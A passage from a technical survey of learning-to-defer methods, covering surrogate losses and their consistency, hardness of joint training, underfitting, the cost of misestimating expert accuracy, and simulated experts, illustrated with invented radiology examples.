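Bayes consistency assumes unlimited data and a free choice among all functions. In practice, a developer picks a class of functions, such as linear models or neural networks of a certain size, and fits one of them to a finite set of examples. If the class doesn't contain the best possible classifier, the consistency proof no longer applies, and the function in the class with the lowest surrogate loss may make many more errors than another function in the class.

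Ordinary classification has the same problem. Mozannar and Sontag cite a result showing that, with two classes, training a linear classifier with a convex surrogate can give an arbitrarily high error rate if even the best linear classifier makes some errors. Deferral adds a complication because, when the model is limited, the best classifier depends on which cases the expert will handle.

### Two groups and one straight line

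Mozannar and Sontag's example has two groups of inputs and two labels, and the classifier and the deferral rule must each split the inputs with a straight line (or a flat plane, with more than two features). In the smaller group, a line separates the labels well. In the larger group no line does, because part of the boundary is curved and part depends on information that only the expert has. The expert labels the larger group perfectly. Another line separates the two groups.

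Training the classifier alone minimizes its average error over both groups, and the resulting line will probably fit neither. If the developer trains the deferral rule together with the classifier, the classifier can fit only the smaller group while the rule sends the larger group to the expert.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the larger group makes up 60% of the inputs, and that the expert is always right on it but right on only half of the smaller group. A classifier trained alone gets 70% right in each group. Confidence comparison defers the larger group and keeps the smaller one, for a system accuracy of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. A classifier fitted only to the smaller group might get 95% right there and 50% right in the larger group. With the same deferrals, system accuracy rises to 98%, although the classifier's own accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. A better estimate of the expert's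 accuracy would not close this gap, because confidence comparison already defers the right cases.

Mozannar and Sontag tested the idea in 200 simulated trials. Each trial had ten features, two groups of random relative size, and 1,000 examples each for training and testing. The simulated expert used the best possible boundary for one of the groups. Joint training with α = 0 raised system accuracy by an average of 6.39 percentage points over confidence comparison (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06). It also matched an oracle that had access to each example's group and trained its classifier only on the group the expert's boundary was not chosen for (a difference of 0.22 points, interval −1.71 to 2.15).

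The whole gain came from setting α to 0, which drops the label term on examples the expert got right and leaves a softmax loss that is not Bayes-consistent. Neither the consistent version, α = 1, nor α = 0.5 did better than confidence comparison, because the classifier was still being fit to both groups. The simulation is therefore good evidence for adapting a weak classifier to the expert, but not for using Bayes consistency to choose a loss. The simulation also suits joint training unusually well, because the models are linear and a linear rule can find the boundary that the expert's skill follows.

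### A guarantee for limited models

Mozannar and Sontag proposed a different test for this situation. A problem is realizable for a model class if the class contains a classifier and a deferral rule that together make no errors. A surrogate loss is realizable-consistent if, on every such problem, minimizing it within the class gives a pair with zero system error. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that every pair whose surrogate loss is within δ of the minimum has a system error of at most ε.

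Neither kind of consistency implies the other. Bayes consistency applies to every data distribution but only to an unrestricted class of functions, while realizable consistency applies to restricted classes but only to problems with a perfect solution, which are rare in medicine.

The softmax loss is not realizable-consistent, because it trains the classifier to predict labels even for examples the system will defer. In the two-group example, the larger group keeps shifting the classifier's line away from where it should be.

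The mixture-of-experts loss, the multiclass version of the loss that Madras and colleagues used, does have the property. With p_y for the softmax probability of the true label and d for the predicted probability of deferring, it is

L(x, y, m) = −(1 − d) · log p_y + 1{m≠y} · d

Multiplying all the scores of a zero-error pair by a larger and larger number leaves its decisions unchanged but moves its probabilities towards 0 or 1. On inputs the classifier keeps, d goes to 0 and p_y goes to 1, so both terms go to zero. On deferred inputs the expert is right, so the second term is zero, and the first goes to zero because 1 − d shrinks much faster than −log p_y can grow. The loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero. Conversely, every example the system gets wrong has a loss of at least 0.35 (half the natural logarithm of 2), so a loss near zero means an error rate near zero. The argument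 works for any class that is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a member's scores by a constant gives another member. Linear models and common neural networks are examples.

The mixture-of-experts loss is not Bayes consistent. It is also not convex, so gradient descent may settle in a poor local minimum. In the linear simulation, training with this loss did 2.01 points worse than joint training with α = 0.

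### Why no efficient method always finds the best pair

The lack of convexity is unavoidable. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied problems with two labels in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule that together make no errors are guaranteed to exist. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below one half, the rate of random guessing, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. Without an expert, the problem is easy, because a linear program finds a linear classifier that separates the labels whenever one exists.

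The proof starts from a problem that Khot and Saket had shown to be hard in 2011, learning the overlap of two half-planes from examples. Suppose the label is 1 for points on the positive side of both of two different lines and 0 everywhere else, and the expert always answers 0. A system can then be perfect by deferring every point on the negative side of the second line, where the expert's 0 is correct, and classifying the rest with the first line. With this expert, every system built from a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule answers 1 exactly in the overlap of two half-planes. An algorithm that could find a good classifier and deferral rule could therefore also solve the hard problem.

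The theorem implies that no convex loss can be realizable-consistent for linear models, because a developer could minimize such a loss efficiently, which would contradict the theorem. But the theorem is about the worst case, and real data may be much easier.

Training examples are expensive because each needs both an expert's answer and a true label, so developers often keep a pretrained network fixed and train only its last layer, which is linear. For this linear case, Mozannar and colleagues wrote the training problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each example has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the system defers and one for whether the classifier errs. Commercial software can solve the program exactly for fairly large data sets, but running time becomes a problem as they grow. Developers can limit deferrals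 or require equal error rates across demographic groups by adding linear constraints.

For larger problems they proposed a new surrogate. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

L(x, y, m) = −log(s_y + 1{m=y} · s_⊥)

When the expert is wrong, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. When the expert is right, the loss depends only on the sum of the outputs for the correct label and for deferral, so the system can do either without increasing the loss. The classifier therefore doesn't have to fit the cases the expert handles. The loss is realizable-consistent for model classes closed under scaling. It isn't convex, but gradient descent still reached zero training error in the paper's realizable linear experiments.

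On simulated data with a perfect linear solution, the integer program and the new surrogate both came close to zero test error, and none of the older methods did. Mozannar and colleagues then added noise, which raised the best possible error rate to 7.5%. With 1,000 examples, the integer program reached 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the softmax loss, the best of the older methods, 21.4%. The integer program finds the pair with the fewest training errors, so its gap from 7.5% is mostly due to having only 1,000 examples. The surrogate's error is 6.6 points higher than the integer program's because it minimizes a stand-in for the error count.

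### Getting both kinds of consistency

Mozannar and colleagues could not prove or disprove that their surrogate is also Bayes-consistent. In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong, in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, settled the question by deriving a whole family of losses that includes it. They began by rewriting the system's 0-1 loss. If the expert is wrong on an example, the system errs unless it predicts y. If the expert is right, the system errs unless it predicts y or defers. Replacing each of these conditions with a smooth function gives

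L(x, y, m) = 1{m≠y} · Ψ(s_y) + 1{m=y} · Ψ(s_y + s_⊥)

where Ψ is any decreasing function that reaches 0 at 1. With Ψ(t) = −log t, this is the surrogate of Mozannar and colleagues. Mao and colleagues proved that the losses are realizable-consistent under mild conditions. For the logarithm they also proved that the system's excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss, the same bound that Cao and colleagues gave for the asymmetric softmax. Bayes consistency follows, because the bound goes to zero along with the excess loss.

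The proof for the logarithm assumes that the expert is a fixed function of the input, so the same film always gets the same answer. The result can fail for a radiologist who also has the patient's notes or who is inconsistent. Suppose a film has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two labels, and the radiologist is right 72% of the time whichever label is true. The classifier can be right at most 70% of the time, so the system should defer. But minimizing the average logarithmic loss gives outputs of 0.476 for the likelier label, 0.143 for the other and 0.381 for deferral, so the classifier answers. The system starts to defer such films only when the radiologist's accuracy passes 75%.

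The version with Ψ(t) = 1 − t doesn't have this defect. With q_k for the probability of each label and a for the expert accuracy, its average at one input is

1 − Σ over k of q_k · s_k − a · s_⊥

This is the error rate of a system that picks each action at random with the probabilities s. It is lowest when all the probability is on the best action, whatever kind of expert produced a. Mao and colleagues prove consistency for this version with any deferral cost between 0 and 1, which covers an expert who is right only some of the time. However, 1 − s_y barely changes with the network's weights when s_y is close to 0, so training does little to correct a network that is confidently wrong. The 0-1 loss has a more severe form of this problem.

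The choice of loss mattered much less on real data. Mao and colleagues compared six losses on hate speech, photographs and predictions of reoffending, all with recorded human answers. On each data set, including the reoffending data, where the models were linear, the best and worst losses were less than one percentage point apart in system accuracy. The spread between runs was often as large as the differences between losses.

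Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the family to several experts. In this setting, the proof of realizable consistency requires Ψ to be bounded, which rules out the logarithm, and they proved Bayes consistency only for 1 − t. In tests with two simulated experts, each of whom knew 30% of the classes, the new loss was slightly more accurate than two older ones but sent far more cases to the experts, which matters when their time costs money. On photographs of house numbers, the new loss reached 96.08% accuracy with the classifier answering 27% of the inputs, while the older losses reached 95.91% and 95.78% with the classifier answering 65% and 79%.

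### How much the expert's mistakes teach

Even with a perfect training method, a developer has only a finite set of examples. Mozannar and Sontag proved a generalization bound, a limit on how much worse a system can do on new data than the best system in its class. It applies to two-label problems and to the pair (ĥ, r̂) with the fewest errors on n training examples. If β is the expert's error rate, then with probability at least 1 − δ

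L(ĥ, r̂) ≤ L(h*, r*) + R_n(H) + R_n(R) + R_{nβ/2}(R) + 2√(log(2/δ) / 2n) + (β/2) · exp(−nβ/8)

Here h* and r* are the best pair in the classes H and R. R_n(H) is the Rademacher complexity of H, which measures how well functions in H can fit random labels on n examples. It shrinks as n grows and is larger for more flexible classes.

The unusual term is R_{nβ/2}(R), the complexity of the deferral rule on a sample of only nβ/2 examples. If a radiologist misread 10% of 1,000 films, this term would be as large as if there were only 50 films. For many model classes, complexity falls with the square root of the sample size, so the term would be about 4.5 times as large as it would be for all 1,000 films. Intuitively, a deferral rule has to learn where the expert fails, and a good expert provides few examples of failure. Mozannar and colleagues' bound for the integer program also depends on n times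 the expert's error rate.

When the expert never errs, Mozannar and Sontag's bound reduces to an earlier one for rejection, and they take this as evidence that deferral needs more data than rejection. An upper bound alone can't establish this, because deferral may need less data than the bound allows for. The bound also applies only to the classifier and deferral rule that together minimize training errors, and no efficient algorithm can always find that pair.

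### Underfitting

A classifier underfits when it does badly even on its own training data. A deferral cost c can cause this in a joint loss, because the softmax loss then gives every wrong label a weight of c on films the radiologist misread. In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues compared this to label smoothing, a training technique that deliberately gives wrong labels a little weight. Each wrong label's weight is small, but there may be a thousand wrong labels, so the total can be large.

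Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, calculated the effect. At the optimum, the gap between the best label's output and any other label's is the true gap in probability divided by

1 + (1 − c) · a + K · c · (1 − a)

The last term grows with the number of labels K. If the expert is right 60% of the time and the true gap is 0.4, the results are:

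| Number of labels | Deferral cost | Divisor | Gap in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.247 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.54 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 41.54 | 0.010 |

The best label still has the highest output, so the loss remains Bayes-consistent. With limited data, though, a network can easily swap two labels whose targets differ by 0.01. The problem would hardly affect a system with only two labels, such as one that detects pneumonia. Narasimhan and colleagues demonstrated it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using a small network as the classifier and a larger one as the expert. As they raised the cost of deferring, the classifier's accuracy on its own training data fell substantially. The one-vs-all loss, which they extended to include a cost, underfitted in the same way.

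They proposed two post-hoc methods, which add the cost after the classifier has learned its labels. The simpler one trains with no cost to estimate the class probabilities and the expert accuracy, then defers when the expert accuracy minus the cost c is at least the highest class probability. A developer can then try any value of c without retraining. They recommend making the estimates with a softmax over the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for the expert, the same form as the loss that Montreuil and colleagues proposed in 2026. The other method freezes the class scores and trains a new deferral score, weighting each example by the actual costs of keeping it and deferring it.

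Liu and colleagues objected that retraining the deferral rule takes an extra step and extra data. They instead proposed a joint loss that adds the weight c only to the label with the highest current score, rather than to every label. The divisor, 1.58 in the example, then no longer depends on K, and the loss is still Bayes-consistent.

Using several experts raises the divisor even without a deferral cost, and two years later Liu and colleagues measured the resulting increase in error. Having more experts to choose from can never make the best possible system worse, but it made the trained systems worse. On ImageNet, with simulated specialists in different dog breeds, going from 4 experts to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.74% to 48.00% with the softmax loss and from 45.77% to 66.56% with the one-vs-all loss.

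The shared divisor can't fully explain these results, because the one-vs-all loss has no shared divisor and still did much worse. Each output is trained on its own yes-or-no question, so at the optimum the class estimates are the true probabilities. Perhaps training on twenty questions about experts interferes with learning the labels in the layers that all the outputs share.

Their remedy of rewarding only one correct expert per example keeps the divisor at or below 2 however many experts there are. With it, the softmax system's error rate on the dog task stayed between 41% and 43% throughout. The pattern also appeared with real annotators on the MiceBone image data set, where going from 2 annotators to 8 raised the softmax system's error rate from 15.17% to 16.72% without the remedy but lowered it from 15.23% to 13.35% with it. The remedy's guarantee of Bayes consistency assumes that adding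 the most accurate expert to a group always raises the chance that someone in it is right by more than adding any other expert would. This is plausible, but it can fail if the best expert's correct answers mostly duplicate the others'.

### Training the parts together or one after the other

Supporters of two-stage training point out that the classifier usually already exists. Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, have large language models in mind, which could take weeks or months to retrain together with a deferral rule. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, make the same argument about pretrained models in general and add that a deferral rule should work at different deferral rates without full retraining.

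Separate parts are easier to inspect and replace. A hospital can test a fixed classifier on every kind of film before deciding anything about deferral, and it can check its radiologists' predicted errors against their records.

Fixing the classifier changes the best deferral rule. Soen and colleagues state the new rule for a general loss. For the 0-1 loss, the rule is to defer when the expert's accuracy on a case exceeds the fixed classifier's by at least the deferral cost. Suppose a film has a 0.7 probability of showing pneumonia, and the fixed classifier says that it doesn't. The classifier is right with probability 0.3, so a radiologist with an accuracy of 0.55 should read the film if the deferral cost is at most 0.25, even though the best possible classifier would be right with probability 0.7.

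Learning this rule is also an easier problem. With one expert, it amounts to two-class classification of whether the classifier or the expert does better on each input, with examples weighted by how much worse the wrong choice is. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) show that the logistic loss with these weights is both realizable-consistent and Bayes-consistent. It is convex for a linear rule, which doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because the difficulty there came from searching for the classifier and the rule together. With more than one expert, their proof of realizable consistency assumes that no more than one of the classifier and the experts is right on any example. Easy cases, which they all get right, violate this assumption.

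Two-stage training can find only the best deferral rule for the classifier it starts with. In the invented example, the system reaches 88% with the classifier trained alone, and no deferral rule can raise that to the 98% that joint training reaches. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that a small classifier may use its capacity on cases the expert finds easy. Joint training also needs only one network, while confidence comparison needs two, and Mozannar and Sontag credit this for joint training's advantage when examples are scarce. If the classifier is already close to the best possible one, joint training can add little.

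A jointly trained classifier may also have a high error rate on deferred cases, because training did not reward it for learning them. This does no harm as long as the deferral rule keeps sending those cases to the expert and the expert stays as accurate as in the training data. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding an ordinary cross-entropy term so that the classifier learns from every example. With that term the loss is no longer realizable-consistent, so they tune the deferral threshold on validation data.

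## Theory: what a wrong prediction of human error costs

Every deferral system relies on estimates of how accurate the expert and the classifier are on a given input. Both estimates will be somewhat wrong, but an error does harm only if it changes who answers.

### The cost at one input

Let a be the expert's true accuracy on an input and b the probability that the classifier's answer is right. The system estimates these as â and b̂, and defers to the expert when â ≥ b̂. If it picks the weaker of the two, the chance of a wrong answer rises by |a − b|.

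Suppose the expert is better but the system keeps the case, so a > b and â < b̂. The gap splits into three parts:

a − b = (a − â) + (â − b̂) + (b̂ − b)

The middle part is negative, so the gap is smaller than the sum of the other two, which are the amount by which the system underrates the expert and the amount by which it overrates the classifier. Swapping the roles gives the same result for a needless deferral. A wrong choice therefore never costs more than the two estimation errors added together. Averaging over inputs gives the total:

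L(h, r̂) − L(h, r*) = E[ |a(x) − b(x)| · 1{r̂(x) ≠ r*(x)} ] ≤ E|â(x) − a(x)| + E|b̂(x) − b(x)|

Here r̂ is the system's rule and r* is the best rule for the same classifier. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove the equality for cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one that serves as the expert. If there is a deferral cost c, a − c replaces a and nothing else changes.

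Some invented numbers show how loosely the size of an estimation error is tied to its cost:

| Case | True accuracy (classifier, expert) | Estimates (classifier, expert) | Sum of estimation errors | Choice | Extra errors per 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.80, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.02 | Keep | 1 |
| Wide gap, smaller error | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.08 | Defer | 0 |
| Wide gap, larger error | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.12 | Keep | 10 |
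| After an input shift | 0.60, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.30 | Keep | 25 |

In the near tie, rating the expert at 0.40 instead of 0.79 would still add only one error per 100 inputs, because the loss can't exceed the true difference in accuracy between the expert and the classifier. In the last row, a hospital has bought a new scanner. The classifier used to be right on 90% of films, so it was correct not to defer them to the expert. It is right on only 60% of the new films, but its estimated accuracy hasn't changed.

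The average is taken over the inputs the system receives in use. Suppose 70% of films are near ties that all go to the wrong party, 20% have the wide gap and a quarter of these go to the wrong party, and 10% come from the new scanner. The three groups add 0.7, 0.5 and 2.5 errors per 100 films, so a tenth of the films cause two thirds of the added errors. If the new scanner's share grows to half, the total rises from 3.7 to 13.2, even though the individual estimates are as accurate as before.

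Good calibration doesn't rule out a large loss either. Suppose the expert is 95% accurate on half of the films and 65% accurate on the other half, and the system rates the expert at 0.80 on every film. The expected calibration error is zero, because the expert is right on 80% of the films rated 0.80. If the classifier is 85% accurate on both halves, the system never defers and reaches 85%, while the best rule defers on the first half and reaches 90%. The bound depends on the error at each input, but calibration error averages over all inputs with the same rating.

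### Which estimate is wrong, and in which direction

Prediction errors can change a decision only if the system misjudges the classifier and the expert by different amounts. If it overrates both by 0.05 on a film, it makes the same decision. If it overrates only the classifier, by 0.05 on every film, it behaves as if the developer had set a deferral cost of 0.05. A threshold tuned on validation data can correct this.

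Errors may also partly cancel after an input shift. Suppose the new scanner's films are harder for the radiologist too, so that her true accuracy on them is 0.75 instead of the estimated 0.85. The system still keeps the films, but the loss is 15 errors per 100 films instead of 25, even though the estimates are worse. This cancellation isn't guaranteed, because people and neural networks often find different images hard.

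Input shift makes the estimates less accurate, while expert shift changes the true accuracy that â is meant to match. After an input shift, the classifier's estimate and the model of the expert can both fail, because both depend on the same unfamiliar image. A developer can detect the classifier's failure by checking it against true labels on recent films, but detecting an expert shift also requires the radiologist's recent answers.

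Overrating and underrating the expert have different worst cases. A system that overrates the expert on every case defers them all, so it is as accurate as the expert working alone, which is what the hospital had before it bought the system. This assumes that the extra work does not tire the expert. If the system instead underrates the expert on every case, the classifier handles them all, and after a bad input shift it could be far less accurate than the expert.

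### Why "defer" and "keep" labels are not enough

A developer might try to avoid estimating accuracies by marking each training example "defer" or "keep" and training a binary classifier on the marks. The mark is obvious when only the model or only the human was right. When both were right or both were wrong, the developer has to choose a mark by convention, say "keep".

Consider three films that look alike to the system, in two possible worlds:

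| Film | World 1 | World 2 | Mark in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Only the classifier is right | Both are right | Keep |
| Second | Only the classifier is right | Both are wrong | Keep |
| Third | Only the expert is right | Only the expert is right | Defer |

The marks are identical, so any method that sees only the marks learns the same rule in both worlds. In World 1, keeping such films gives an error rate of 1/3 and deferring them gives 2/3. In World 2, the rates are reversed. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) proves that a different convention doesn't help. For every deterministic way of turning the two facts into one mark, two data distributions produce the same marks, but each distribution's right rule has a loss of at most 1/3 on it and the other's rule has a loss of 2/3.

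The failure occurs because the method records four possible outcomes with only two marks. When accuracy is the only goal, adding a third value is enough to fix it. One method that Jitkrittum and colleagues test gives each example the value 1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the classifier was right, and 0 otherwise, then trains a model to predict the average. That average is −1/3 in World 1 and 1/3 in World 2, which gives the right decision in both. Jitkrittum and colleagues bound the average cost of such a rule by twice the square root of the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of validation examples grows. The second is the mean squared distance between the true gap and the best approximation in the chosen model class, which more data does not reduce.

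Other goals require more than the gap. Charusaie and Samadi work out the best rule under demographic parity, a fairness requirement that the share of "yes" answers be about equal across groups of people. The comparison then includes the probability that the expert will answer "yes", which a system can't derive from the expert's accuracy. Estimation errors can also break the fairness limit as well as raise the error rate. To be confident of meeting a limit on new data, a developer has to aim for a stricter one, tightened by the size of the estimation error plus a margin for the limited sample.

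### When the classifier's confidence is enough

Chow's rule ignores the expert, so a wrong prediction of human error can't affect it. It is optimal when the expert is equally accurate on every input, but Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. If ranking inputs by the classifier's true accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the classifier's true accuracy minus the expert's, then a threshold on the classifier's true accuracy matches the best rule at every deferral rate.

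Deferring the least confident cases first can therefore be right even when the expert's accuracy varies a good deal. Suppose the classifier is right on 95%, 80% and 60% of three kinds of film, and the radiologist on 97%, 90% and 75%. Both are less accurate on the same films, but the radiologist's advantage grows from 2 to 10 to 15 points as the classifier gets worse.

Ordering cases by the classifier's confidence works poorly when the expert is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small image classifier on all the classes of ImageNet, and a larger one on all the dog pictures and a varied fraction of the rest. When the larger network was trained on every picture, a confidence threshold did about as well as comparing the two models. When it was trained on only 2% or 4% of the non-dog pictures, the threshold wasted deferrals on pictures that the specialist was bad at. Label noise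 also wasted deferrals, because neither model can beat chance on classes with random labels, but low confidence still sends those inputs to the expert. The threshold also did worse than comparing the models when the mix of classes changed between training and testing, because the larger network was better at classes that had been rare in training.

Replacing the threshold with a model of the expert helps only if that model is accurate enough. If a radiologist's accuracy ranges from 0.85 to 0.90, a constant guess of 0.875 is off by at most 0.025, and the bound above limits the loss from ignoring the variation to 2.5 errors per 100 films. A learned predictor that is typically off by 0.05 could easily do worse. One of Jitkrittum and colleagues' learned rules overfit badly, although it was a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units. This happened when the specialist had also been trained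 on 8% of the non-dog pictures, which made its advantage harder to predict.

### What the expert sees outside x

Expert accuracy given x is an average over all the information the expert has and the system lacks. Suppose a radiologist reads a certain kind of film correctly 98% of the time with the patient's notes and 72% without them. If half the patients have notes, the average is 85%. A classifier that is 80% accurate on these films should defer all of them, though it would do 8 points better than the radiologist on those without notes. A better estimate of the radiologist's accuracy given x can't recover those 8 points. The deferral rule would need another input, such as a flag for whether notes exist.

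The average also depends on how common the hidden information is. If a new records system leaves only a quarter of the patients with notes, expert accuracy on the same films drops to 0.785 and the classifier should handle all of them. The images and the radiologist's skill are unchanged, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

Choosing treatments is harder than reading films, because treatment records show only what happened under the treatment the doctor chose, whereas a film has the same true label whoever reads it. If doctors mostly gave a drug to patients who looked frail, without recording the frailty, the drug will look worse in the records than it is. Frailty is then a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. It biases the system's estimate of its own performance, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't remove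 the bias. A doctor who can see the frailty may still choose well, which is a strong reason for deferring.

Researchers have tried several ways to find the cases where this matters. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) computes an interval for how much a treatment would help a patient, and widens it to allow for hidden confounding and a lack of similar patients. The system defers if the interval includes zero. In a test on a data set with one variable hidden, error rates fell as the system deferred more cases. *When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) extends Mozannar and Sontag's cost-sensitive approach to this setting. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* that this makes the training target depend on each patient's raw outcome, which is noisy.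 They compute the best and worst possible average outcomes for each treatment, and make deferral more likely the more the two ranges overlap.

The width of those ranges depends on a number Λ, which Li and colleagues use to limit how far the hidden factor can move the odds of treatment. If half of the patients with a given record received the drug, Λ = 2 means that the true probability for any one of them was between 1/3 and 2/3. The right Λ can't be determined from the data, so someone has to choose it. Li and colleagues also assume that deferred patients will get the treatment that the same expert would have chosen in the past. Overlap between the ranges indicates doubt about which treatment is better, but it isn't evidence that the doctor chooses well between them. The experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data, so they can't show whether real doctors do.

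### Feedback only from deferred cases

Updating the estimates from cases seen in use can correct underestimates of human error more easily than overestimates. The system learns whether the expert is right only when it asks, and it asks less often when it expects the expert to be wrong.

Suppose the system has no record of a new radiologist, so it defers the first five films of some type and then compares the radiologist's score with the classifier's accuracy of 0.80. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time has about an 8% chance of making at least two mistakes in those five films. The score is then 0.60 or lower, so the system stops deferring films of that type and gets no new readings to correct the score. This causes 10 extra errors per 100 films of that type for as long as the system runs. If the radiologist's true accuracy is instead 0.70, there is a 17% chance that the first five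 readings are all correct. The system then keeps deferring, but the radiologist's later mistakes lower the score until the classifier takes over.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem. A language model answers questions with varying confidence, and the system must learn how often the model is right at each confidence level. The experts are always right, so deferring a question reveals whether the model was right. If the model happens to be right unusually often early on at some confidence level, the system accepts its answers at that level from then on, and so never collects the data that would show they are less accurate than they seemed.

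They have the system act on a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy statistically compatible with the record. When the record is small, the estimate is low, so the system defers and collects more evidence. The total loss is the sum of the true decision gaps over all the wrong choices, as in the derivation above. They prove that this loss grows at most logarithmically with the number of queries if every confidence level is clearly on one side of the threshold, and at most roughly as the square root of that number otherwise. The threshold depends on how many queries are waiting for an expert, because each deferral delays later ones. When the queue is long, the system accepts answers it would otherwise send for review.

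For the same reason, a system that doesn't know the expert's accuracy should be optimistic about it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers the general setting, in which the system sees only the result of the action it took. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) study experts whose answers the system learns to correct, such as a weather model that always forecasts too high. Until the system learns the correction, the expert looks worse than it will be once corrected, and the system may stop asking it too early. To prevent this, their method adds a bonus to the value of asking any expert whose corrected error could still turn out to be low.

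These guarantees require feedback that a hospital may not have. Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert's answer is the truth, and the weather forecasters learn the next day's temperature whether or not they asked anyone. A radiologist's reading of a deferred film is only an opinion, and somebody still has to establish the right answer, perhaps by a biopsy months later. A simple precaution is to defer a random 2% of the cases that the system would have kept. If the expert is 10 percentage points less accurate than the system on them, this adds two errors per 1,000 cases, compared with a permanent 100 per 1,000 from wrongly ignoring a good expert.

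### Deferral rules with their own error bars

Comparing â with b̂ gives only "defer" or "keep", with no indication of whether the estimates rest on thousands of examples or on five. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, address this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to turn a single prediction into a set or interval that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Applied to the deferral rule, it can return "defer", "keep" or both. Their workshop version describes two ways to handle the uncertain cases, abstention and consensus prediction, which relies on the classifier and the expert together. They report safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech.

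An interval for the expert's advantage over the model is more useful than a set of possible decisions. Suppose the interval is −0.01 to 0.02 on one film and −0.20 to 0.30 on another. Both intervals include zero, so the set is "defer or keep" for both films. But on the first film the wrong choice is worse than the right one by at most 0.02, so it makes sense to use a second reader only for the second film.

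*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) applies the conformal method to the classifier instead. If the set of plausible labels contains only one, the classifier answers. Otherwise the system picks an expert from a pool, using records of which labels each expert tends to confuse. The method needs no training, but the records don't affect whether it defers. Like Chow's rule, it therefore defers cases where the classifier is unsure even when the experts are worse.

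Conformal guarantees require the held-out data and the data in use to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. An input shift breaks this condition, and so does an expert shift if the interval concerns the expert. The guarantee is also an average, so a 90% interval may contain the truth for 95% of common films and only 45% of the rarest tenth. Conformal methods capture the uncertainty that comes from having few examples well, but they don't account for changes that are absent from the held-out data.

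### Deferring regardless of who is more accurate

The deferral described so far is a way to get more right answers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a different property, deference, in which an AI system leaves certain decisions to humans even when it estimates that it would choose better. Its analogy is a doctor who is confident that a bedridden patient should have an anaesthetic to help with sleep. The law requires consent, and the doctor expects the patient to refuse, but must still ask rather than slip the drug in with the patient's other medicines. A learning-to-defer system that aimed for the best outcome would not ask in this situation.

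The UK rule that a human must sign every X-ray report works in the same way. It doesn't depend on an estimate of human accuracy, so it still applies when that estimate is wrong. The human also sees every case the rule covers, so the feedback problem doesn't arise.

The chance that a system is wrong about its own accuracy doesn't by itself justify deference beyond the ordinary rule, which gives each case to whoever has the higher estimated accuracy. Suppose the system's accuracy is estimated at 0.95 and the expert's at 0.85, but there is some chance that an unnoticed shift has cut the system's true accuracy to 0.60. Keeping the case gains 0.10 if the estimate is right and loses 0.25 if it is wrong, so deferring is better when the chance of a shift is above about 29%. But above that point, an estimate that included this chance would already be below 0.85, and the ordinary rule would defer too.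 Deference adds something only if the developers don't trust the system to include the right amount of doubt in its estimates, or if they value something besides accuracy, such as the patient's consent or people's ability to correct the system. Critch and Krueger stress this ability and want AI systems to seek out human correction, especially on decisions that could make later correction harder.

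Always deferring to a person loses the full difference in performance on every case where the system is better, and that loss can be large. Critch and Krueger give the example of an AI system that manages a city's electrical grid and defers to a single person on whether to shut it down. A bad decision by that person could kill many people. They add that some situations may be too complex for people to reason about, or may trigger their biases, and that a system handing over control has to allow for this. A self-driving car, for example, must account for the driver's reaction time. Even a system that defers as a matter of principle may need a model of human error to decide how and when to hand over.

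## Experiments with simulated experts

Learning to defer needs the expert's answers both to learn where the expert errs and to score the system on the inputs it defers. Few public data sets have a human answer for every input, and those that do are small. In the benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues, CIFAR-10H has 10,000 photographs, the chest X-ray set about 4,000, ImageNet-16H 1,200, and COMPASS, which concerns reoffending, 1,000. The X-ray set also makes the expert look more accurate than an outside radiologist would, because the true label is the consensus of several radiologists and the "expert" is one of them, picked at random.

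Most researchers therefore take a large data set with true labels and write a program that simulates an expert. The answers cost nothing, and the researchers know the expert's true accuracy on every input, so they can work out the optimal rule and measure how far a trained system falls short of it.

### How researchers program an expert

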